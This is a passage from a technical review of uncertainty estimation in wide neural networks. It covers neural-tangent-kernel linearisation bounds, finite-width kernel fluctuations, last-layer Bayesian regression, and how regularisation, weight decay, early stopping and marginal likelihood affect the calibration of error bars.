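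The proof uses two facts. In a wide network, moving the weights by a distance ρ changes the gradients of the output by at most about ρ(log r)ᶜ/√r. Training moves the weights by no more than a fixed total distance C, however wide the network is, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially. The gradients at the end of training are therefore within about C(log r)ᶜ/√r of their initial values, and adding up the resulting error in the outputs over training gives the bound.

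The constants depend on the data. Without the penalty, C equals 3√N·G·R₀/κ, where G bounds the length of the gradient at a single input, R₀ bounds the length of the vector of initial training errors, and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width NTK matrix on the training inputs. Since R₀ grows like √N, C grows like N/κ, and following these quantities through the rest of the proof shows that C₂ grows like (N/κ)³. If N doubles and κ stays the same, the width has to grow about 64-fold to keep the same guarantee. The required width also grows as κ falls, which usually happens as the training inputs crowd together. The theorem also excludes ReLUs, because it assumes that the activation function's slope has no jumps.

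The required width also depends on the network's depth. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) point out in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* that the rate is usually stated as 1/√width, which leaves out this dependence. In one published result the required width grows with the sixth power of the depth, and in another it grows exponentially with depth.

Few papers turn such bounds into numbers. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) does so for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified its proof. The theorem guarantees, with a probability set to 99% in the table below, that the training error decays exponentially because the kernel hardly changes. The theorem requires a much larger width to keep the kernel near its starting value than to make it start near its infinite-width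 limit.

| Training points | Width for the kernel to start near its limit | Width for the kernel to stay put in training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The ranges come from numerical estimates of κ for ten random draws of the inputs. Zhu also shows that a sharper variance estimate would reduce the width needed for a kernel-concentration step like the first one by a factor of 36 to 53 with 16 points and 94 to 121 with 32. The second column of widths would still determine how wide the network must be.

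These widths are sufficient, but the proofs give no reason to think they are necessary. Measurements on ordinary networks are much more favourable, though inconsistent. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly like 1/width, faster than the 1/√width in their bound. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and their co-authors trained networks on a synthetic problem and three large regression datasets. The largest gap between the network and its linearisation on held-out inputs shrank steadily with width but was still considerable at small widths.

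Wenger and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compared a three-layer network with 128 units per layer, a common choice for regression, with its infinite-width Gaussian process. The predictions and error bars were very different, and making the network ten times wider barely reduced the difference. They also tested how much the gradients change when the weights move a set distance in a random direction. With one hidden layer and 16 data points, the change was still above the theoretical threshold at a width of ten million. For a convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude above the threshold, and adding data increased the gap.

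The gradient test is strict. Its threshold is a sufficient condition for a second-order optimiser to converge quickly, and its random moves may be larger than those in real training. The comparison with the infinite-width process is more worrying, but Lee and Calvo-Ordoñez instead compared a network with its own linearisation. A network can stay close to its linearisation while its kernel is far from the infinite-width limit.

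Linearisation error doesn't matter for the last-layer model, because that model is linear in its weights at any width. It does matter when someone uses the infinite-width formulas to predict the spread of fully trained networks, or treats a trained network's features as if they were still random.

### How much the kernel varies between networks

The last-layer kernel's fluctuation around its limit shrinks like 1/√r, but it grows with depth. For a ReLU network without biases, the growth is easy to work out for k(x, x), which sets the prior variance at x.

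Scale the weights as in the earlier examples, so that k(x, x) averages 1. Given the previous layer, each unit receives a Gaussian input, and the square of its activation is k(x, x) for that layer times 2·max(0, z)², where z is standard normal. The factor 2·max(0, z)² has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. Averaging over r units gives a variance of 5/r. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies k(x, x) by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 5/r, and after L layers

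E[k(x, x)²]/E[k(x, x)]² = (1 + 5/r)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/r).

With two hidden layers of 50 units, as in many of the regression experiments described earlier, the standard deviation of k(x, x) is 46% of its mean. It falls to 12% of the mean with three layers of 1,000 units, but is more than eleven times the mean with 100 layers of 100 units.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that for fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation, the ratio of the kernel's mean square to its squared mean lies within constant factors of e^(5·depth/width). If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel therefore does not converge to a fixed function. Their result covers only the kernel of an input with itself, and they note that deep, narrow networks of this kind are numerically hard to train. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows more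 generally that the leading finite-width corrections are proportional to depth divided by width when the starting variances are chosen so that signals neither grow nor fade with depth.

Far from the data, the last-layer variance is close to s²k(x, x), so two networks that differ only in their random seed can give quite different error bars there. Part of the difference is a common factor across all inputs, which fitting s² removes. Close to the data, the posterior variance depends much less on the prior.

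The mean predictions also vary between feature draws, but this part of an ensemble's variance shrinks quickly as the width grows. In the earlier example, with one training point x₁, a perpendicular test input x and a label of 1, the mean prediction k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁) is about 0.318, with a standard deviation of 0.89/√r. At 100 units the means therefore contribute a variance of 0.008, against about 0.9 from the last layer, so the feature draw hardly matters when there is one data point.

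It matters much more once N is comparable to the width. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) describes the kernel matrices in that regime as random matrices, with eigenvalues far from those of the infinite-width limit. Small errors in the entries can coexist with large errors in the eigenvalues. If N is larger than r, at least N − r eigenvalues of the last-layer kernel matrix are exactly zero, while the infinite-width matrix usually has none. The same work compared that limit with networks of several widths trained by noisy gradient descent, and the Gaussian-process prediction for random features didn't hold consistently across widths. With a different scaling of the weights, under which features still change at large width, the finite networks agreed with their own limit. (*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*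 (2023) likewise finds that networks which learn more are closer to the corresponding limit. A later section takes up learned features.)

### The number of training points per last-layer unit

If we take the features as given, we can calculate exactly how the posterior variance depends on N and r when there is no regularisation and the features come from a Gaussian distribution.

Let each φ(x) be a vector of r independent standard normal numbers, and let λ go to zero. The posterior variance is then v(x) = σ²φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x). Averaged over new inputs, this is σ² times the trace of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. By symmetry, every diagonal entry of that inverse has the same expected value, so one entry is enough. A standard fact of linear regression is that the first entry equals 1 divided by the sum of squared residuals from regressing the first column of Φ on the other r − 1 columns. That sum follows a chi-squared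 distribution with N − r + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(N − r − 1). Adding up r such entries gives

mean v = σ²r/(N − r − 1), for N > r + 1.

The features have to be Gaussian, and those of real networks usually aren't. Gaussian features don't have to be independent or have equal variances, because any invertible linear change of the features leaves v unchanged when λ is zero.

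With 100 training points, the mean variance at new inputs is 1.02σ² for 50 units and 10σ² for 90 units. With 10,000 training points and 50 units, it is 0.005σ². The variance at the training inputs averages only σ²r/N, which for 90 units and 100 points is 0.9σ², about one-eleventh of the mean variance at new inputs.

If the true function is a weighted sum of the features and σ² is right, then all of these variances are right too. The expected squared error of the prediction at a new input is also σ²r/(N − r − 1). When r is close to N, the predictions are bad, but the error bars correctly grow with the errors.

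### When a narrow network can't express the target

Suppose instead that the true function has a part g(x) that no weighting of the last-layer features can reproduce. Let g have variance b² and, to keep the calculation simple, let it look like independent noise to the regression. The posterior variance, with σ² set to the true label noise, is the same as before. The actual squared error is

b² + (σ² + b²)·r/(N − r − 1),

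in which the first term doesn't shrink with N. The table takes 50 units, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.25. The last column is approximate, because it treats the variance as equal at all inputs.

| Training points | Mean posterior variance | Mean squared error in f | Coverage of the 90% interval for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.53 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.316 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.256 | 18% |
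| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.251 | 6% |

More data makes the network more accurate but its intervals for f less well calibrated. The posterior describes uncertainty about the r output weights, which shrinks quickly as data accumulate, and does not account for the possibility that no setting of those weights reproduces f. Wilson and colleagues found that the last layer had the worse free energy at random initialisation in this same regime, where N is far above the width.

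Fitting σ² to the data makes label intervals correct on average but leaves the uncertainty about f too small. With 10,000 points, the noise variance estimated from the residuals is about 1.25. The predictive variance for a new label is then 1.256, which agrees with the actual squared error on labels, so a calibration test on held-out labels would not detect the problem. But v is 0.0063, about forty times smaller than the squared error in f. An active-learning program or bandit algorithm uses v, so it would treat f as almost fully learned.

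An ensemble of narrow networks with different features can detect part of the misfit, because each network has a different best approximation to g, so the networks still disagree however large N becomes. Their disagreement can't exceed the average squared misfit, and it is smaller if all the networks err in the same direction.

### Exact results for random features

In this simple model, fitting the noise also goes wrong near r = N. For a fixed λ, the overall scale that maximises the marginal likelihood sets σ² to yᵀ(y − μ)/N, where μ is the vector of predictions at the training inputs. As λ goes to zero this becomes the ordinary mean squared training error, which averages (σ² + b²)(N − r)/N and so falls to zero as r approaches N. Multiplying it by 1 + r/(N − r − 1) gives the average predictive variance for a label:

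(σ² + b²) · (N − r)(N − 1)/(N(N − r − 1)).

The predicted variance is nearly constant in r. For N = 100 it is 1.01(σ² + b²) with 50 units and 1.10(σ² + b²) with 90, while the actual squared errors on labels are 2.02(σ² + b²) and 11(σ² + b²). The error bars miss almost all of this rise because the growing uncertainty about the weights and the shrinking noise estimate nearly cancel. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − r instead of N would correct the noise estimate here.

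Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, find the same behaviour in a more realistic model. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the features come from a random hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function. The target is a linear function plus a random nonlinear one, with label noise. They fit the noise variance by marginal likelihood as above, let d, N and r grow in fixed proportions, and compare the limits of the predictive variance and the squared error. As λ goes to zero, the error diverges at r = N, but the predictive variance stays finite. In simulations with d = 100 and N = 300, the variances were close to the limiting formula.

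When N is far above r and d, the best λ is zero, and the predictive variance minus the true noise variance equals the squared error. This equality depends on the fitted noise including the misfit, as it did in the example with 10,000 points. Baek and colleagues say that the variance of f alone would be a worse estimate for networks with fewer features than data points, and that the sample sizes needed for agreement are unreasonably large for many problems.

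When r is far above N, how the variance compares with the error depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the linear part of the target divided by that of everything else. The nonlinear part counts as noise because, in these proportions, N is too small for the model to learn it. Below a critical ratio, the λ that minimises the error also makes the variance match the error. Above that ratio, the best λ is zero and the variance exceeds the error, so the intervals are too wide. With a linear target, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and N = 3d, the intervals were too wide over a broad range of network widths, even with the best λ for each width.

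The same model is overconfident near r = N and underconfident when it is very wide and the labels are clean. Baek and colleagues suggest that this underconfidence could help explain the "cold posterior effect", in which artificially sharpening a Bayesian neural network's posterior improves its predictions. They offer this as a heuristic, since sharpening the posterior in their own model wouldn't change the mean prediction.

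These results concern averages over inputs and training sets. In 10,000 simulated draws, the distributions of the average variance and the squared error both looked roughly Gaussian, but they hardly overlapped near r = N. Whether the intervals cover f at the nominal rate also depends on how these quantities vary between draws, and Baek and colleagues offer only conjectures about that variation.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) work out the analogous limits for two-class problems in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. Their labels follow a noisy logistic model of Gaussian inputs, with N = 2d, and even a classifier using the true probabilities would be wrong 33% of the time. They measure calibration by how often the predicted class is right on inputs where a classifier's confidence is 75%.

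Without regularisation, an ordinary classifier on random features is overconfident at every width. The overconfidence is worst at the width where a linear boundary first separates the two training classes perfectly. At that width, its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and predictions made with 75% confidence are correct only 50% of the time. Test error also peaks there, then falls again as the network gets wider, a pattern called double descent. Tuning the regularisation strength λ for the lowest classification error removes the peak in error but not the peak in overconfidence, even for a classifier that averages over the last-layer posterior. At a fixed number of samples, increasing the width well past the point of separation improves calibration.

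Clarté and colleagues got much better calibration from the same posterior average when they chose λ by marginal likelihood. The calibration error was then close to zero at all widths, with no peak, but the classification error was somewhat higher. The Laplace approximation was less dependable because it always lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident classifier but harms one that is already well calibrated. At some noise levels and sample sizes, it was underconfident even without regularisation. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the calibration error to about 0.1% and removed the peak.

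The two papers seem to disagree about marginal likelihood because they use it differently. Clarté and colleagues use it to choose λ, which gives enough regularisation at the threshold to prevent the blow-up. Baek and colleagues use it to choose only the scale, with λ fixed by other means, and their mismatch at the threshold appears as that λ goes to zero. Both papers study features from random hidden layers. Baek and colleagues' mathematics extends to any features that behave like Gaussian ones in high dimensions, and Clarté and colleagues cite a conjecture that trained features do.

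### Ensembles on real data

Elsharkawy and colleagues measured how the spread between narrow networks changes with N, using 30-unit layers that were far narrower than the number of training points. On all three datasets, the mean test loss fell as a power of N, and the standard deviation of the loss across networks fell at nearly the same rate. The ratio between the two stayed roughly constant for large enough N, both in the experiments and in the infinite-width prediction.

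This ratio did not fall towards zero at these training sizes. It would have if the networks had converged on the same wrong function, because the differences between them would have disappeared while the loss stayed high. By contrast, the variance of a single last-layer model on 30 features shrinks like 1/N regardless of the loss.

Order-of-magnitude agreement with the infinite-width prediction is too loose for error bars. A nominal 90% interval that is half as wide as it should be covers only 59% of cases. On CIFAR with 2,000 training images, the finite-width ratio also rose sharply when the biases learned faster than the weights, which the infinite-width formula didn't predict. Elsharkawy and colleagues tested only one width, so their data can't show how quickly the gap closes as width grows. Computing the leading finite-width correction from theory would involve arrays with N⁴ entries.

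### Checking a particular network

A practitioner can learn a lot about a network's width from a few refits. The check that takes the least compute uses only the variances the model has already produced. With little regularisation, their average on held-out inputs should be about N/(N − r − 1) times their average on training inputs. If this ratio is 1.1, the layer is well away from the threshold. If it is 5, the predictions are probably poor, and an error bar based on the training residuals is likely to be too small.

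Another check is to refit the last layer on half of the training data with the same features, which requires inverting one more r by r matrix. In the example with 50 units and a misfit of 0.25, going from 10,000 points to 5,000 doubles the posterior variance v from 0.005 to 0.010, but raises the squared error in f only from 0.256 to 0.263. On real data, we can observe only the error on labels. If that error hardly changes while v doubles, the remaining error is noise or misfit, which v does not measure.

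Retraining at twice the width distinguishes noise from misfit. If the wider network has a clearly lower held-out error, the narrower one couldn't express part of the target. For a fair comparison of the variances, σ² and the function's prior variance, s²‖φ(x)‖², should stay the same, which means halving s² unless the features already include the factor 1/√r. If the variance barely changes, it probably no longer depends on the width. If it roughly doubles near the data, as the formula σ²r/(N − r − 1) predicts for N far above r, it mostly reflects the number of output weights. Even when the variances agree, both networks can be miscalibrated, since the kernel they are converging to may be wrong for the problem.

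Training a few networks from different seeds measures the variance that a single last-layer model misses. If the mean predictions differ between seeds by much more than √v, the error bars leave out most of the uncertainty about the features. Adding the variance of the means to the average v includes that uncertainty, but requires training every network in the set.

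## What the regularisation constant does

The width of the last layer limits how many directions of feature space a last-layer model can be uncertain about. The regularisation constant λ = σ²/s² determines the number of those directions in which the data outweigh the prior.

### One direction at a time

Let q₁, …, qᵣ be perpendicular eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ, each of length 1, and let κ₁, …, κᵣ be their eigenvalues. Each κᵢ is the sum of (φ(x)·qᵢ)² over the training inputs, so it measures how strongly the training features point along qᵢ. The posterior covariance σ²(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors. The component of the output weights along qᵢ therefore has posterior variance

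σ²/(κᵢ + λ) = s² · λ/(κᵢ + λ).

If κᵢ is far above λ, this is about σ²/κᵢ and the prior hardly matters. If κᵢ is far below λ, it is about s², the value before any data arrived. At κᵢ = λ the data have halved the prior variance. The variance at an input x adds up the directions, each weighted by how far φ(x) extends along it:

v(x) = Σᵢ (φ(x)·qᵢ)² σ²/(κᵢ + λ).

The prior has the same effect as r extra training points, one for each eigenvector qᵢ, with features √λ qᵢ and label zero. So λ is in the same units as the eigenvalues and can be compared with them directly.

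The fraction κᵢ/(κᵢ + λ) is the share of the prior variance that the data have removed along qᵢ. It is also the factor by which the posterior mean shrinks the least-squares estimate of that weight. Its sum over all directions is the effective number of parameters,

γ = Σᵢ κᵢ/(κᵢ + λ),

which can't exceed r or N. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), used this number to interpret how Bayesian inference sets regularisation constants and noise levels, and credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies a similar sum to the second derivatives of a trained network's loss. A few of those eigenvalues are typically large and the rest are near zero, so the data have determined far fewer parameters than the network contains. For a last-layer model, γ also gives the total uncertainty at the training inputs, because the N posterior variances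 there sum to exactly σ²γ. This sharpens the bound σ²r from the first section.

Suppose four directions have eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. With σ² = 0.25 and s² = 1, λ = σ²/s² = 0.25. Either lowering s² to 0.01 or raising σ² to 25 increases λ to 25.

| Eigenvalue | Share removed, λ = 0.25 | Variance (σ² = 0.25, s² = 1) | Share removed, λ = 25 | Variance (σ² = 0.25, s² = 0.01) | Variance (σ² = 25, s² = 1) |
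|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.800 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.286 | 0.0071 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.0096 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |

The larger λ reduces γ from 3.06 to 1.13. If λ is larger because s² is smaller, every variance falls even though the data determine fewer parameters, because a prior that allows only small weights leaves little uncertainty about them. If λ is larger because σ² is larger, every variance rises.

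### What λ → 0 means

λ can go to zero because the noise variance shrinks or because the prior variance grows. The effect depends on whether ΦᵀΦ has any zero eigenvalues. For small λ,

v(x) ≈ σ² Σ (φ(x)·qᵢ)²/κᵢ + s² Σ (φ(x)·qᵢ)²,

where the first sum runs over the directions with positive eigenvalues and the second over those with eigenvalue zero. With r above N, at least r − N eigenvalues are zero, so the second sum remains and s² sets the variance that is left. With r below N and features of full rank, the second sum is empty and σ² sets the variance.

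Consider a line with an intercept, φ(x) = (1, x), where σ² = 0.25 and s² = 1. The variance at x = 3 is 2.89 with one training input at 1, and 0.51 with three training inputs at 0, 1 and 2. Raising s² to 100 changes these values to 201 and 0.58. Dividing σ² by 100 instead changes them to 2.01 and 0.006. The accuracy of error bars away from the data depends mainly on the choice of s² when there are more features than data, and on the estimate of σ² when there are many fewer.

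This causes trouble when a modest number of features approximates a kernel that has infinitely many. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* gives an example with 5,000 closely packed training points and 500 random features approximating an RBF kernel. The exact Gaussian process stayed uncertain away from the data, but the 500-feature model extrapolated arbitrarily there, with too little uncertainty, because the largely redundant points had used up its degrees of freedom. This is called variance starvation, and avoiding it often takes far more features than data points.

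### Penalising the distance from the starting weights

In network training, the counterpart of λ is a penalty. Write θ for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values, and suppose gradient descent minimises

½‖y − f‖² + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖².

For the linearised network, the outputs on the training inputs are f₀ + J(θ − θ₀), where J is the matrix of gradients. The objective is then ridge regression on the change in the weights, with y − f₀ as the labels and β in place of λ. The trained function is

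f₀(x) + Θₓᵀ(Θ + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀).

This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel and prior mean f₀. The noise variance is β if s² = 1.

Hu and colleagues proposed this penalty for noisy labels, but they assumed that the network stays in the linear regime. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that it does in their 2026 paper on observation noise, which also gives the bound on linearisation error described in the previous section. Earlier proofs for β = 0 relied on the training error shrinking exponentially to zero, but the penalised network keeps some training error. The new proof uses the gradient of the penalised loss, which still shrinks exponentially because the penalty's curvature β outweighs the small curvature of a wide network's function. With β above zero, the proof no longer requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ on the training inputs to be positive.

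On the robot-arm data, one wide network trained with this penalty, with its random starting function subtracted, had a root mean squared error of 0.099. An ensemble of five wide networks had an error of 0.104, and a wide network without the penalty had 0.788. An approximate Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, a standard kernel not derived from any network, had a lower error than all three, at 0.075. The penalty makes training compute the posterior mean for the neural tangent kernel, which need not be the best kernel for the data.

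The penalty doesn't turn the spread of an ensemble into a posterior variance. The variance over random starts has the same form as it did for noiseless labels, with (Θ + βI)⁻¹ in place of Θ⁻¹. Part of the mismatch is still the one He and colleagues repaired, since the starting functions have covariance K and not Θ. Another part would remain even if only the last layer were trainable. Every run fits the same labels, so the spread omits the effect that different label noise would have had on the fit. For a last-layer model, the variance of the penalised runs along qᵢ is

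s² [λ/(κᵢ + λ)]²,

while the posterior variance has the same fraction without the square. Where κᵢ is 40 times λ, the ensemble's variance is 41 times too small. Adding fresh noise to the labels in each run, as in the sample-then-optimise recipe, restores the missing part.

Starting the output weights at zero removes f₀, but it also makes the gradients with respect to all earlier weights zero at the start, so a wide network in effect trains only its last layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that this gives inference with the NNGP kernel K instead of Θ. In the wide limit, every run also ends at the same function, so the ensemble has no spread.

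### Ordinary weight decay

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Applying it only to the last layer is harmless, since this gives exactly the Gaussian-process mean, but applying it to every layer of an infinitely wide network eventually destroys the fit to the data.

In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by α > 0 multiplies the output by αᵏ and the gradients by αᵏ⁻¹. At very large width, the data barely move any single weight, so a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² shrinks the weights like e^(−λt) with training time t. The kernel is a product of two gradients, so it shrinks like e^(−2(k−1)λt). By t = 1/λ, it has fallen to 14% of its initial value for k = 2 and to 0.25% for k = 4.

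Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, derive this decay using a conjecture about wide networks that has been proved only for polynomial activation functions. For squared error, they show that the network's outputs on the training set go to zero. The network fits directions whose kernel eigenvalue κ is well above λ early, at a time of order 1/κ, and the fit then decays at a time of order 1/λ. With k = 1 the kernel stays constant and training converges to kernel ridge regression. This case includes networks with batch normalisation just before the output layer.

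Finite networks don't collapse completely. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a two-layer network with 100,000 units on a subset of MNIST. Its loss followed the theory until after the loss reached its minimum, but the function did not decay to zero. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) shows that even at infinite width, enough change in the features during training can prevent the collapse. The weight-decay coefficient does not act as a noise variance in a posterior with a fixed neural tangent kernel in either case.

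### Early stopping

Many networks are trained with little explicit regularisation and stopped early instead. For a linear model, stopping gradient descent at time t acts roughly like a regularisation constant of 1/t, as in the refitting sampler from an earlier section. Setting t = 1/λ comes close to ridge regression, though no t matches it exactly in every direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) that with t = 1/λ the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times ridge regression's, whatever the features. If both methods are tuned optimally and the error is averaged over a prior on the true weights, the ratio is at most 1.22.

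So early stopping is a good substitute for λ in the mean but a poor one in the variance. The table gives the share of the prior variance that remains along one direction when many last layers start from random weights and train on the same labels.

| κ ÷ λ | Exact posterior | Penalised towards the start | Stopped at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
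| 10 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

All three give nearly the same uncertainty in directions where the data carry little information. In directions the data determine well, both ensembles have far too little spread, and the early-stopped one has almost none.

### Mismatched values of λ

A value of λ that suits one network can be wrong for a wider one. Most software leaves the factor 1/√r out of the features, so when the width doubles, s² has to halve to keep the function's prior variance the same, and λ = σ²/s² has to double. Leaving λ fixed has roughly the same effect on the mean as halving it in the original network.

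The penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values needs a similar correction. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that, in the standard parameterisation, the penalty coefficient for each hidden layer's weights must be β times the number of units in the previous layer. The multiplier is the input dimension for the first layer and 1 for biases. With 1,000 units per layer, using β everywhere would regularise the weights between hidden layers 1,000 times too weakly.

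When the loss is an average, the equivalent λ also depends on the number of training points, N. If an optimiser adds β times the weights to the gradient of the mean squared error, the equivalent λ is Nβ/2. With β = 0.0001, that is 0.5 for 10,000 points and 50 for a million, although σ²/s² should not depend on N.

People who add a Bayesian last layer to a trained network often keep the network's own prediction as the mean and compute only the variance from the formula. Weight decay and early stopping then determine one λ, and the variance formula uses another. Suppose the model's σ² and s² are correct but the mean comes from a fit with a different constant λ₁. The expected squared error along a direction with eigenvalue κ is then

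(σ²κ + λ₁²s²)/(κ + λ₁)².

For κ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and s² = 1, the formula gives a variance of 0.2, which equals the true expected error if λ₁ = 0.25. With no regularisation in the fit, the error rises only slightly, to 0.25. With λ₁ = 25 it is 0.92, more than four times the stated variance. The error is lowest when λ₁ = σ²/s², and Ali and colleagues note that this holds even without Gaussian distributions, as long as the assumed variances are right.

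Code that inverts these matrices often adds a small number ε to the diagonal for numerical stability, which changes λ to λ + ε. The effect on the variance depends on which of the two algebraically identical formulas the code uses. Suppose σ² = 0.0001, s² = 1 and ε = 0.001, so λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The r by r formula has σ² in front, so in directions without data the variance falls from 1 to 0.09, which makes the model too confident. The N by N formula has s² in front, so the variance there stays at 1, but near the data the model is too cautious because it behaves as if the label noise were 11 times larger. Either ε should be far below λ, or σ² and s² should be restated so that their ratio equals λ + ε.

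### Ways to choose λ

With the eigenvalues in hand, we can write the log marginal likelihood as

−½[‖y − Φŵ‖²/σ² + ‖ŵ‖²/s²] − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + κᵢ/λ) − (N/2) log(2πσ²),

where ŵ is the posterior mean of the weights. The sum over i penalises flexibility. It is the logarithm of what MacKay calls the Occam factor, the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. Along qᵢ that ratio is √(λ/(κᵢ + λ)), so a model pays for every direction in which the data had to narrow a broad prior. Setting the derivatives with respect to s² and σ² to zero gives

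s² = ‖ŵ‖²/γ and σ² = ‖y − Φŵ‖²/(N − γ).

The data determine γ weights, and the residuals, with the remaining N − γ degrees of freedom, estimate the noise variance σ². Since ŵ and γ depend on λ, the usual procedure alternates between applying these formulas and updating λ = σ²/s² until the values converge. After one eigendecomposition of ΦᵀΦ, each new λ takes very little computation. The method needs no held-out data, but it assumes the model is correct, so any misfit inflates σ².

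Cross-validation makes weaker assumptions, since it scores predictions on data that the fit did not use. For a last-layer model, leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't require refitting, because the error at a left-out point is its residual in the full fit divided by 1 − v(xₙ)/σ². The held-out squared error depends only on λ, so we can use it to choose λ but not to set the size of the variances. The held-out NLL depends on both. Leave-one-out errors are valid only if the features were not learned from the same labels, a condition discussed in a later section.

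The third option is to use a measured noise level. Repeated measurements at the same input, or an instrument's specification, give σ² without any model, so only s² remains to be chosen. This is most useful when r is well below N, where σ² sets the variance. A measured value also provides a check on the model. If the marginal likelihood is highest at a σ² several times larger than the measured one, the features are probably missing part of the function, and using the measured value would make the intervals for labels too narrow.

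The three approaches should roughly agree when the model is right and there is enough data. When the model is wrong, the λ that gives the best accuracy can differ from the λ that gives the best calibration, as Clarté and colleagues found for classifiers on random features.

### Why the marginal likelihood fails for linearised networks

For the full linearised model, the marginal likelihood can give badly wrong results even when computed exactly. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) attribute this to two common practices in modern training.

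The classical derivation assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised loss. In practice, training uses noisy gradients and stops when a validation score stops improving, so the weights minimise neither that loss nor the linearised model's loss. The term ‖ŵ‖²/s² then contains the wrong weights. In a toy regression with 2,600 parameters, the resulting error bars were wider than the spread of the labels. This may be because s² = ‖ŵ‖²/γ, so weights longer than the linear model needs would inflate s². The gap between the error bars from the trained weights and those from the linear model's own optimum grew with more optimisation steps.

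Normalisation layers remove the effect of the overall size of the weights that feed into them, so multiplying those weights by any c > 0 leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, because a smaller c always reduces the penalty. The gradients with respect to those weights do change, scaling like 1/c, so with a single λ the error bars depend on c. In practice c depends on the learning rate and batch size, among other things, which have nothing to do with uncertainty.

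To correct the first fault, Antorán and colleagues keep the gradients at the trained weights but find the linear model's own best weights, which is a convex problem. They alternate between this fit and choosing λ to maximise the marginal likelihood, and still use the network's predictions as the mean. To correct the second fault, they give each normalised group of weights its own λ. The best prior variance for that group then scales as c², which cancels the change in the gradients.

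All the compared methods had the same mean predictions, so differences in test NLL came only from the variances. Using the linear model's own weights lowered the NLL from 0.252 to 0.017 on MNIST, with a small residual network and one λ, and from 0.570 to 0.190 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. The evidence for separate λs is less consistent. They substantially lowered the NLL of a network that reconstructs images from noisy measurements (−1.79 to −2.24), but did not help the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation (0.190 against 0.194).

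A last-layer model avoids most of these faults. It is linear in its weights, so solving one r by r system gives their exact optimum. Evaluating the marginal likelihood at the trained output weights instead of this optimum brings back the first fault. Rescaling the features by c is equivalent to multiplying λ by 1/c², so fitting a single λ compensates for the rescaling.

Separate λs also connect the last-layer model to the full linearised one. As the λ for the earlier layers grows without limit, their prior variance goes to zero and only the last layer's contribution remains. Choosing between the two models is therefore a special case of choosing λ layer by layer, and maximising the marginal likelihood can select any model between them.

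## Fitting the overall scale of the variance

Choosing λ fixes the mean prediction but not the overall scale of the variances, so a low test error is no evidence that the error bars are the right size. Two last-layer models can make identical predictions with variances a thousand times apart. To keep the scale separate, write

q(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₓ

for the posterior variance with s² = 1. For any other s², the posterior variance is s²q(x), and a new label has variance s²(q(x) + λ).

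One practical approach is to use the formula for q to determine how the variance changes from input to input, and to fit its overall scale on held-out data. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024) argue for this in detail in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*.

### How rigid a prediction is

Their idea came from models of molecules, which predict a total energy as a sum of contributions from individual atoms. Nobody can measure those contributions, so earlier work asked how firmly the training data pin each one down. Bigi and colleagues apply the same test to any prediction. They force the model's output at x away from its fitted value, refit the weights under that constraint, and see how much the training loss rises. Let g be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, and M the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the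 fitted weights. Moving the output by Δ then raises the loss by about

Δ²/(2gᵀM⁻¹g).

The quantity 1/(gᵀM⁻¹g) is called the prediction rigidity. If the loss is a negative log probability, then Δ is Gaussian with variance equal to the inverse of the rigidity.

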